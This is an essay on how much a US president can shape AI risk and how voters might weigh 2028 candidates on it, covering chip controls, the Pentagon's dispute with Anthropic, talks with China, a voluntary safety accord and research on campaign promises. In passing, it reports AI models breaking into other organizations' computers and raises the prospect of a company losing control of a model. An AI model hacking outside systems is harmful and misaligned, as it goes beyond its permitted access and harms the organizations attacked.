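Export controls on chips may be the president's strongest tool for influencing AI development in other countries. American companies design most of the chips used to train frontier models, and the Commerce Department can forbid their sale abroad without Congress's approval. Biden restricted sales to China from October 2022 and, just before leaving office, issued caps on sales to most other countries. Trump's Commerce Department dropped the caps in May 2025. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

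Tight controls on chip exports to China could reduce AI risk by giving American companies a large enough lead to be somewhat cautious. They could also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. Smuggling and China's own chip industry weaken the controls. Congress can also take back some of the president's power over exports. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists three chip bills that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports. One of them, the AI Overwatch bill, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China.

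The government can also reward or punish companies through its purchases. The Pentagon awarded $200 million AI contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025. It later sought to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but the company would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump banned federal agencies from using Claude, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that also kept the military's partners from using the company's products. According to eWeek, a federal judge blocked the ban in March, calling it retaliation for protected speech, and an appeals court sided with the military in April.

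Anthropic kept its limits, so even this much pressure does not guarantee that a company will give in. The $200 million contract was small for a company that, by September, was planning to go public at a value of more than $2 trillion, although the label put far more business at risk than the contract did. The president was also using this power to try to remove a safeguard. A voter who worries about a government seizing power with AI might want a president to have less of this power, or at least to use it with restraint.

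Emergency powers look stronger on paper than they have been in court. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from companies and make them fill government orders first, but nobody has tested whether it could be used to stop a training run. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, the Supreme Court made him give them back. In February 2026, the Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorize them. That ruling came about ten months after he imposed the broadest of the tariffs, a long time in AI development. A president could therefore slow AI companies for months with an order that judges eventually strike down.

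### Appointees and testers

The president's advisers and agency heads decide how to use these powers. A president can pick White House advisers without Senate approval, and one of them, David Sacks, has had a large influence on AI policy. Cabinet secretaries do need Senate approval, including Lutnick, who renamed the AI Safety Institute and signed the letter to Anthropic.

The renamed institute is the government's main body for testing frontier models. It relies on agreements with companies and can't keep a model off the market. The Commerce Department created it without a specific law, so a president could easily close it. A president could also expand it, but that would take longer because Congress controls the budget and few people know how to test a frontier model for bioweapons knowledge.

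### Talks with China

Only the president and officials who answer to the president can negotiate for the United States. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement needed a Senate vote, whereas a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

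Both agreements are modest. Herd thinks a negotiated mutual slowdown is "quite plausible", and he cites a 2026 speech in which Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi also spoke in Washington of keeping the technology under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. So Trump's disbelief did not prevent an agreement on incidents. A mutual slowdown would be much harder, because each country would need a way to check that the other was complying. A president who doubted the danger would have little reason to spend years working out how to do that.

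### The calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down, a smaller request than an immediate halt.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) explained why companies could not do this alone. One company can let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, and Amodei committed Anthropic to that. But some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging", since competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law. He argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

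Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas (2026) in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*. Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Sacks also asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, a challenge that Bolt (2026) welcomed in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Sacks is right that any company can slow its own work, but a careful company that does so alone may let a less careful one overtake it.

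Even so, on 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack other systems.
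2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". The same day, according to Basu, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models broke into other organizations' computers. An internal team and a board committee might have made those warnings harder to ignore, but under the accord nobody outside the company could have forced the executives to act on them.

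Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. A "speed limit" would make them wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The government would also gain some control over the pace of frontier development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days and that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has begun with its own 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

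*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to protect themselves. But in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would normally want the opposite on both. Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei from the other side, arguing that even the best practices Anthropic hopes its rivals will copy are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

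### What lies outside the office

A president could press companies to accept some of Amodei's proposals, but a lasting power to block a training run would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Parks (2026), in *Dario Amodei renews call for AI guardrails with second public essay*, expects his proposals could reach a decisive point there. But most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both houses. Trump could sign such a bill, since the accord acknowledges that laws may eventually make sense. If he vetoes it, the winner of the 2028 election may decide whether it becomes law.

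States can act sooner. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Several leading AI companies are based in California, and the law remained in force after Trump's December order. It is fairly mild. Fines are limited to $1 million per violation, and the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before he signed SB 53. Congress could still override the law. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would set federal rules for AI and temporarily suspend certain state laws.

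The companies make many of the most important decisions themselves. McGuire points out that leading laboratories kept their most advanced models from the public for fear of misuse, though no law required them to. A president also can't control foreign developers. If a Chinese company publishes a model that anyone can download, Lutnick can't cut off access to it by sending a letter.

### When it matters most who is president

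The change of president in 2025 changed what the government required far more than it can be shown to have changed the danger. Under Biden's reporting rule, officials would have learned about new models and their test results, but they would have had no power under it to stop a model, and the rule would not have kept OpenAI's agents off the internet. The new administration repealed the rule, but when the danger from hacking became obvious, it began reviewing models before release and briefly forced two of them offline. Events can push presidents with very different views toward similar actions, so two candidates would probably differ less in what they did than in what they planned.

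The gap could be much larger in a crisis. If a company told the White House that it had lost control of a model, the president might have hours to decide whether to shut down data centers, warn Beijing or accept the company's assurances. Congress and the courts would have no time to correct a mistake. The choice of president would also matter a great deal if Congress passed a strict AI bill without enough votes to override a veto, or if China became willing to negotiate a slowdown. It would matter much less if the danger grew slowly, because Congress, the states and later presidents would have time to respond.

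The group that backed Harris in 2024 guessed that the better president would cut the chance of an AGI catastrophe from 35% to 30%, about a seventh. A reporting rule or a voluntary accord seems very unlikely to reduce the risk that much. A binding law, or an agreement with China that gained the extra year or two Amodei wants, might do more, but nobody has tested either.

Candidate B's testing rule falls in between. B could order federal testers to prepare on the first day and could press companies to cooperate, much as Trump's administration pressed Anthropic. B would probably need 60 votes in the Senate to make the tests compulsory for every company and to keep the next president from canceling them with a signature.

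## Whether the candidates differ on AI risk, and whether their positions can be believed

The voter in Pennsylvania knows that B wants compulsory testing and A does not. Voters in the real election have less to go on. *Democrats are most excited to support three candidates for 2028* (Wolf, 2026) describes the race as the most open since 2008. In early December 2026, possible Democratic candidates were still working out their positions on AI, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *Democratic Presidential Contenders Study Up On AI* (2026). Republicans are easier to predict because they are in power. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) describes their approach under Trump as laissez-faire with occasional interruptions. But the Republicans who might succeed Trump don't all agree with him.

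### Eight possible candidates

Stokel-Walker profiles eight leading potential candidates, five Democrats and three Republicans. A voter who cares about AI risk would want to know what each has said about an AI catastrophe, what each has done in office, and what remains unclear.

**Pete Buttigieg (Democrat).** In *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*, Buttigieg (2025) called the physical dangers "obviously enormous" but wanted to draw more attention to work, wealth and citizenship. On 13 September 2026, five days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Buttigieg said on television that "of course" AI poses a threat to humanity. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) reports that he called for federal regulation like that of nuclear energy or aviation. New reactors and airliners need government approval before they go into service, so the comparison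 suggests a stricter rule than B's, but it isn't a plan. When Buttigieg was transportation secretary, from 2021 to 2025, his department made companies report crashes involving automated driving systems, but he has never held an office with power over frontier AI.

**Ron DeSantis (Republican).** As governor of Florida, DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" in December 2025. It covered parents' control over their children's use of chatbots, insurers' use of AI to reject claims, and the costs of data centers, none of which is AI risk. But he objected when Trump moved against state AI laws, arguing that an executive order cannot override them. Mills and Curi count him among the loudest Republicans on state regulation. If he kept to that view as president, he would leave California's safety law alone. His views on what the federal government should do about frontier models are much less clear.

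**Kamala Harris (Democrat).** Harris said in a speech in London in November 2023 that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. On the same trip she announced the AI Safety Institute. The institute and the voluntary commitments she had helped obtain from companies were Biden administration policies, so they don't show what she would have done as president. They also date from a time when models were far weaker.

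**Gavin Newsom (Democrat).** Newsom has the longest record on AI risk, because he has governed California since 2019 and many frontier AI companies are based there. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue developers whose violations caused harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In his veto message Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

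A year later Newsom signed the milder SB 53, which requires neither audits nor a means of shutting models down. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's announcement, he signed two more bills, which deal with independent assessments and audits. The legislature's session had ended on 31 August, so the bills were not a reaction to Coxon, though the timing of the signing may have been. Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to speed up a law that calls for independent oversight and "kill switches", according to *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026).

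Newsom has therefore come to accept at least two ideas from the bill he vetoed. He may have been waiting for better-written bills, or he may have resisted strict rules until they became popular. The record fits both explanations, but they lead to different predictions about what he would do as president if his donors and economic advisers opposed a new rule.

**Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat).** Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* reported that in late 2025 a spokesperson for Ocasio-Cortez would not say whether she supported a halt to data center construction. By August 2026 she was leading the House bill for a national halt. She has also spoken about chatbots and suicide among children, and she sponsored the House version of a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. A national halt might reduce AI risk even if that isn't her aim. It is unclear whether she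 believes AI could cause a catastrophe.

**Jon Ossoff (Democrat).** At a campaign rally in September 2026, Ossoff, a senator from Georgia, said a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs", strengthen defenses against bioterrorism, demand a law from Congress and lead the world toward an AI treaty. In 2023 he chaired a Senate hearing on AI and human rights. He also voted against a ban on state AI regulation, but the vote was 99–1, so it reveals little about him. He has never run a government, and a president who wanted inspectors inside private labs immediately would need the companies' consent or an existing law that allowed it.

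**Marco Rubio (Republican).** Rubio's public record on AI is mostly about China. As a senator he pressed for tight limits on selling it advanced technology. In November 2025, when he was secretary of state, The Wall Street Journal reported that he was among the officials who advised Trump against letting Nvidia sell China its most advanced chips. Taking that position inside an administration that wanted to sell more is better evidence that he means it than a speech would be. But wanting to deny China chips doesn't show that he worries about American companies losing control of their models, and his views on that are hard to find.

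**JD Vance (Republican).** Vance wants faster AI development and distrusts companies that ask for regulation, but he has not ruled out catastrophe. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI was getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. His answer leaves open what he would do if China agreed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that as vice president he has praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A vice president cannot sign executive orders, so voters have to guess how much of the administration's record is Vance's own.

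The candidates differ on AI risk. Buttigieg, Newsom and Ossoff have called for binding federal action, while Vance prefers voluntary cooperation. DeSantis and Vance appear to disagree about the states' role, which could matter in a Republican primary. For Harris, Ocasio-Cortez and Rubio, a voter would have to infer a current position from an old speech or a stance on a different issue.

### What changed between August and September

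In August 2026, Otterbein and Thompson asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates about Bernie Sanders's call to stop building uncontrollable machines. Only one gave a direct answer, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. None endorsed a halt, and almost none criticized the idea. Harris, Newsom and Buttigieg were among those who did not respond. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff talked about data centers and declined to comment on halting the technology. Representative Ro Khanna of California mentioned a conversation about AI with Pope Leo.

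Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to objecting. Asked about uncontrollable machines, he said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" That is a reasonable question, because a pause helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. But Emanuel wanted to use it to plan how to meet America's energy needs, which addresses data centers rather than the danger he was asked about.

A month later many of the same politicians were talking about catastrophe. Within a day of Coxon's announcement, at least 22 elected officials, all but three of them Democrats, had responded to him by calling for legislation, by a count Beeton cites. Khanna proposed a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted a regulatory system that would let research continue. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona called AI "a true existential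 threat". Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois described it as "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" in ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly, also an Arizona Democrat, planned a bill to make AI companies pay into a fund for displaced workers, which addresses job losses rather than AI risk.

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had moved especially far. In September 2025 he promised to "defeat China in the battle for AI supremacy". A year later he wanted federal rules that would require independent oversight and "prioritize safety above all else". Both statements could be sincere, since a governor can want to beat China safely. The evidence had also changed by then, because several companies' models had broken into other organizations' computers. But public opinion had shifted in the same direction, so it is hard to tell whether he was responding to the evidence or to the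 polls.

Not every candidate who supported rules supported a halt. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Days before they announced it, Pritzker rejected such a ban, arguing that it was impossible because AI already exists. His reason is weak, since the ban would cover systems far more capable than today's. Still, he clearly answered a question that most of the possible candidates had avoided in August, and voters can hold him to his answer.

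### How often politicians keep their promises

Researchers who check campaign promises find that they are worth something, though many voters assume otherwise. In the largest comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, including the United States. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed a party to an action or outcome that someone could later check. Parties that entered government were significantly more likely to see their pledges fulfilled than parties that did not, and parties that governed alone did best, whether or not they had a legislative majority.

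American studies also find that presidents try to do much of what they promised. Krukones (1984), in *Promises and Performance*, concluded that presidents from Woodrow Wilson to Jimmy Carter kept about three-quarters of their promises. Fishel (1985), in *Presidents and Promises*, studied presidents from John F. Kennedy to Ronald Reagan and found that many pledges failed more because Congress opposed them than because presidents changed their minds. Royed's earlier comparison of Britain and the United States supports this finding. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives, who controlled Parliament, fulfilled more than 80% of their pledges, well above the rate for Reagan's Republicans, who had to share power with Democrats in Congress.

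The fact-checking organization PolitiFact is stricter, because it counts compromises separately. It rated just under half of Barack Obama's promises as kept and about a quarter as compromises. For Trump's first term, it rated about a quarter as kept and more than half as broken. The two presidents' rates are not fully comparable, because PolitiFact tracked more than 500 promises for Obama and about 100 for Trump, and it counts a pledge to leave a popular program alone the same as a pledge to rebuild the health system, which is much harder to keep.

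The research supports taking specific promises seriously, especially when a president can carry them out alone. Trump could repeal Biden's order on AI without Congress, and he kept his promise to do so on his first day. B's promise of a testing rule is harder to keep because making the rule compulsory would probably take an act of Congress. If a voter thinks B has a 40% chance of getting the law through, the promise is worth about 40% as much as the law, plus whatever B could achieve by pressuring companies.

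These averages are less useful for AI risk than for taxes. Much of what candidates say about AI risk is too vague to count as a pledge. Nobody could check in 2033, for example, whether a president had taken the threat seriously. Ossoff's inspectors and Khanna's certification rule are specific enough, but neither was a promise made in a presidential campaign. Ossoff was describing what a capable president would do, and Khanna was telling the government what to do now.

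The studies also begin with the promises parties make when they run, so they miss positions candidates abandon beforehand. Axios' *Dems weighing 2028 campaigns run from 2020 positions* (2026) reports that possible Democratic candidates have changed their views on border security, crime, climate change and other subjects since 2020. A candidate who takes a position on AI in September 2026 has to keep it through a primary and a general election before the research on pledges applies to it. AI will also have changed a lot by January 2029, and a president may have good reasons to drop a promise designed for older models.

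### The 2024 predictions, two years later

Voters can now partly check the predictions made by writers who compared Trump and Harris on AI in 2024. The group that backed Harris was largely right to think that a president's response to new evidence would matter more than their stated position. Voters could have predicted the repeal of Biden's order from Trump's stated position, but not that in June 2026 his administration would invite companies to submit models for review and then force two of Anthropic's models offline.

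The group also expected Trump to respond badly to new evidence, but his record is mixed. When models became much better at hacking, his administration acted within months, without a fatal incident to prompt it. When AI executives warned in September about losing control of their systems, Colvin reports, he called the fears a "HOAX" and described himself as the only guardrail AI needs. Two weeks later he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. He also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He evidently believes in the technology's power more than in its dangers.

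The group had rated Trump moderately better than Harris at taking unusual steps, and the letter to Anthropic was unusual. The group had also worried about his respect for legal limits. The courts disagreed about his ban on Anthropic's products, which supports that worry but doesn't settle it.

The effective altruist case for Trump included a prediction that Republicans would be able to act on a danger that was still theoretical. The administration first did the opposite, removing the reporting rule in January 2025, when the danger was most theoretical. The reviews of 2026 fit the prediction better, since they aim to catch dangerous abilities before release. The case also stressed the need to reach AGI before China. An administration committed to that goal would have had a strong reason not to let China buy more powerful chips, but Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell them.

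Thomas Friedman predicted that Trump lacked the temperament to build a global coalition on AI. In February 2025, the United States declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, which about 60 countries supported. But in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the United States would propose an incident warning system with China. These steps go further than Friedman's column suggested, although an arrangement between two countries is not a global coalition.

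Nobody can check Harris's position the same way, because she lost. Her supporters can reasonably say that she would have kept Biden's order, since she had helped produce the policies around it, but they can't show that she would have done anything stronger. Republicans would probably have controlled the Senate and could have blocked a binding law. She might have reviewed models before release earlier than Trump did, or relied on the voluntary commitments for longer than was wise. It would be unfair to compare Trump's actual mistakes with an imagined Harris presidency that made none.

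The group's guesses about the odds of a catastrophe under each candidate are even harder to check. No AI catastrophe had happened by December 2026, which is consistent with both guesses. Even in 2032, one outcome under one president could not show whether the difference in risk between the candidates was as large as the group thought, zero, or negative.

### What predicts conduct better than a slogan

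Since a president's response to events matters so much, voters need evidence of how candidates behave when a position becomes difficult. A vote in Congress can provide it if the result was close or the candidate's own party was divided. Ossoff's vote on state AI laws reveals little, because the result was not close and his party was not divided. Signing on to the Sanders and Casar bill would reveal more, because most possible candidates have avoided supporting a halt. So would opposing it openly, as Pritzker did. But backing a bill that has no chance of passing is an easy way to look serious, and a voter should give more credit to a senator who negotiated the text of one that could pass.

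Laws that governors have signed are stronger evidence, because companies have to obey them. Newsom signed SB 53 and the later audit bills. Pritzker signed an Illinois law in July 2026, two months before the executives' warnings made such laws popular with much of his party. It requires AI companies to have outsiders audit their safety plans every year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to senators and former officials, who have had nothing to sign. It may also give governors too much credit for work their legislatures did. A voter can correct for this by checking whether a governor weakened the bill before signing it, and whether the state then hired anyone to enforce it.

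Every candidate will eventually hire advisers, and those choices are evidence of how the candidate would handle AI. Trump's choice of David Sacks as an adviser has shaped the administration's AI policy more than any sentence in the Republican platform. The main campaigns should have policy staff by late 2027. A candidate who hires people who have tested frontier models or negotiated with China will be better prepared than one who hires only pollsters and former lobbyists. Advisers can leave or lose arguments, so these hires are a better guide to a president's first year than to the fourth.

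Many statements about AI now carry very little political risk for candidates. In November, Democrats who had no common AI policy united to condemn Trump for pressing Nvidia to take Huang back, according to Cooper and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump's intervention on behalf of Jensen Huang gives Democrats another 2028 target*. The Democrats may have been right, but criticizing a president from the other party requires no sacrifice. DeSantis took more of a risk when he opposed Trump on state AI laws, because many Republican primary voters admire Trump. A Democrat would take a comparable risk by telling building unions, which want the construction jobs, that a data center must wait until its owner accepts safety tests.

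Even promises that carry political risk become easier to make when voters demand them. In a Hart Research poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early states, 88% wanted the nominee to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year and 83% wanted the nominee to refuse money from AI companies, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24. Party officials and strategists saw the results at a meeting hosted by Who Decides, a group that favors regulation. Nearly every Democratic candidate therefore has a reason to promise the law, whatever they believe. Refusing the money would still be a sacrifice, especially after Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had championed an AI safety bill, lost a congressional primary in which AI companies spent millions against him.

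For the voter in Pennsylvania, the best evidence about B would be something B did before testing became popular, or kept doing after a company or B's own party objected. The voter should assume a smaller risk difference than the platform suggests if B has never faced such a choice, or if A, like Trump, might start testing models once the danger became obvious.

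## What happens when some voters choose on one issue

Voting on AI risk could matter even if it doesn't get the safer candidate elected, because politicians who expect to lose votes over an issue sometimes change their position on it. People who vote on AI alone could therefore influence candidates they never vote for. There are very few such voters so far, and they could also harm their cause.

### Widespread worry, few votes

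In October 2026 a New York Times/Siena poll asked people to name, in their own words, the issue that mattered most in deciding their vote. The economy was named by 22%, and AI or data centers by less than 0.5%, tying for 19th place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. Yet in a late September AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

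These answers are compatible because the polls asked different questions. People could tell AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast without weighing it against other issues, but to answer the Times/Siena question they had to weigh it against the cost of living, immigration and everything else. Even someone who is terrified of AI has no reason to call it the deciding issue if they see no difference between the candidates on it, and 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said they could trust neither party to handle AI well.

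The format of the question also matters, because people who have to think of an issue themselves may forget one they would have picked from a list. The answers that Ipsos (2026) published for the "most important problem" question in August did not include AI, and 7% of adults chose "other". But a list doesn't raise the numbers much. When Puck (2026) offered AI as an option in July, 4% of voters ranked it first or second among the issues facing the country, compared with 45% for the cost of living. An organization that Alex Bores started after losing his congressional primary commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of them said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about.

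Polls that ask whether an issue is "very important" are especially poor guides to how people will vote. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. They could say the same about protecting workers and promoting innovation without having to choose among the three.

Support also tends to shrink when people can change the law. *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (Grossmann, 2022) discusses research by Jonathan Robinson, who compared opinion in the states with ballot measure results. Policies that large majorities supported in polls usually had much closer results at the ballot box, partly because the campaign reminded voters that they were being asked to change current law. A presidential vote is an even weaker measure of support for one policy, because it also covers every other policy.

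Still, hardly anyone chose a candidate based on AI in 2024. In an October 2026 Times/Siena poll of battleground states, fewer than 1% of respondents named AI, though that was more than named crime, gun policy or racism.

### How a small group can move politicians

Some of the most feared issues in American politics get equally low numbers in polls. In Gallup surveys from 2017, less than 0.5% of respondents called abortion the country's most important problem, less than 2% named gun control, and less than 3% named the environment. In *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019) try to explain how such small groups get their way.

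Their leading example is gun control. After a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, polls showed that 90% of Americans wanted more background checks on gun buyers. The Senate failed to pass them the following April. President Obama said this was because the opponents, though outnumbered, "make sure to stay focused on this one issue during election time."

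In political science, an issue public is a group of people who care passionately about one policy question. In *Government policy and citizen passion*, Krosnick (1990) found that members of an issue public think about their issue often, rarely change their minds about it, and choose among presidential candidates partly on that basis. Most Americans belong to very few of these groups. Their interests, their values and the communities they identify with determine which ones.

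Ryan and Ehlinger (2023), in *Issue Publics*, concluded that these groups exist but are smaller and narrower than researchers had assumed. There may be several issue publics for AI. A family fighting a data center next door, an illustrator who has lost work to image generators and someone who fears human extinction could all tell a pollster that AI is their top issue, but they want different things from a president. The Times/Siena figure combines AI with data centers, so the share of people voting on AI risk is probably even smaller.

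Krosnick also found that people who care intensely about an issue tend to see the candidates as further apart on it. They may know more about the candidates' positions, or they may exaggerate the gap. A voter who spends hours a week reading about AI risk should therefore double-check any estimate of the difference in risk between the candidates. Later researchers have disagreed about whether people who call an issue important are more likely to vote on it, so a survey alone cannot prove that a voting bloc exists.

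Bouton and colleagues studied politicians' behavior instead. In their model, a group's weight is its size multiplied by how much its members care. They assume the majority doesn't care enough about these issues to change its vote, so a senator only has to compare the minorities on each side who do. A senator who disagrees with the stronger minority must choose between following their own convictions and winning that minority's votes. Because voters remember recent decisions best, the senator can vote by conviction early in the term and give the minority what it wants as the election approaches.

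The Senate is a good place to test this idea because senators serve six-year terms and a third of the seats are up for election every two years. On any bill, some senators will face voters soon and others won't for years. The researchers compared senators in the last two years of their terms with the rest, then compared each senator with the same senator at other points in the term.

| Issue | Intense minority | Votes studied | Change as an election approached |
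|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Supporters of gun rights | 15, from 1994 to 2012 | Democrats became 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights |
| Environment | Environmentalists | 397, from 1971 to 2012 | Republicans became 1 to 2 points more likely to vote for environmental protection |
| Abortion | Strong groups on both sides | 51, from 1997 to 2012 | No significant change in either party |

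Senators voted with their party on abortion throughout their terms. They had little to gain by switching sides, because a vote that pleased one group of voters would anger the other.

Other results support the idea that senators shifted because they feared losing. Those who were retiring or had won their last election by a huge margin did not shift. Democrats shifted on guns only in states where the gun-rights group, which the researchers measured by subscriptions to two gun magazines, was medium-sized. In the model, senators can ignore a very small group and must always satisfy a very large one. Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, sided with gun owners on only one of his 11 gun votes in the study, in 2008, when he was up for reelection.

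Comparing senators with themselves is convincing because a senator's basic convictions probably don't change on a six-year cycle. But 15 gun votes is a small sample, and the effect on environmental votes was much smaller than the effect of party. Republicans were about 38 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for environmental protection, and an approaching election closed only one or two points of that gap.

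If presidents behave like senators, AI voters would have the most influence over the president elected in 2028 during 2031 and 2032, before a possible reelection. That may be too late if companies build the most dangerous systems in 2029. A second-term president, like a retiring senator, doesn't face another election. Candidates also have little reason to court AI voters in California or Wyoming, which are the presidential equivalent of safe seats.

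### Carson's case for intense AI voters

Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network of super PACs, applies this reasoning to AI. Hashim and colleagues quote him as saying that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if they are a small fraction of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues add that guns and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet the people who vote on them alone can swing elections.

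A small group of single-issue voters could plausibly decide a close state. In 2016 Donald Trump won Pennsylvania by about 44,000 votes out of some 6.2 million. If 0.4% of those voters, about 25,000 people, had switched from Trump to Hillary Clinton, she would have won the state. But people who vote based on AI could have this effect only if they agreed on which candidate to support and were willing to switch parties, because those who would have voted for that candidate anyway don't change the result.

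Groups funded by the AI industry reply that people don't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups are trying to take credit for victories they didn't cause. They have a good case based on the polling, but campaigns evidently think AI can win some votes. In almost half of the key battleground races for the House, the Democrats' campaign committee posted suggested messages that mentioned AI and data centers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in the Democrats' ad spending, ahead of crime.

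Politicians have to guess what people who vote on AI want, though, because ballots don't record voters' reasons. The Democratic committee's messages focused on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for data centers. An ad in Montana was an exception, with the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Someone who votes on AI because they fear extinction may therefore get a moratorium on data centers, which might do little to reduce that risk.

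Organized groups can correct this by telling politicians why their members voted as they did. Bouton and colleagues think this is how the National Rifle Association gained its influence. It had modest funds but about 4 million members, many of whom voted on guns alone. Carson's network can pay for ads, but super PACs don't have millions of members who vote together.

AI differs from guns in ways that could help or hurt Carson's strategy. On guns, the intense minority opposed what most Americans wanted. Voters who want stricter rules for AI companies would be pushing the way most people already lean, which makes their influence easier to defend as democratic. Few voters seem to want faster AI development, let alone base their vote on it. But opponents of strict rules are well funded. Bouton and colleagues note that interest groups spent relatively little on guns, abortion and the environment,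 while AI super PACs on both sides had already spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections by June, according to Fortune (2026). Politicians may find it harder to follow a few intense voters when well-funded groups threaten to spend against them.

### If AI safety becomes one party's cause

Climate change shows how an issue can lose support in one party. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, roughly three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Republican leaders took longer to split from Democrats on policy, and John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential nominee, still promised to cap carbon emissions.

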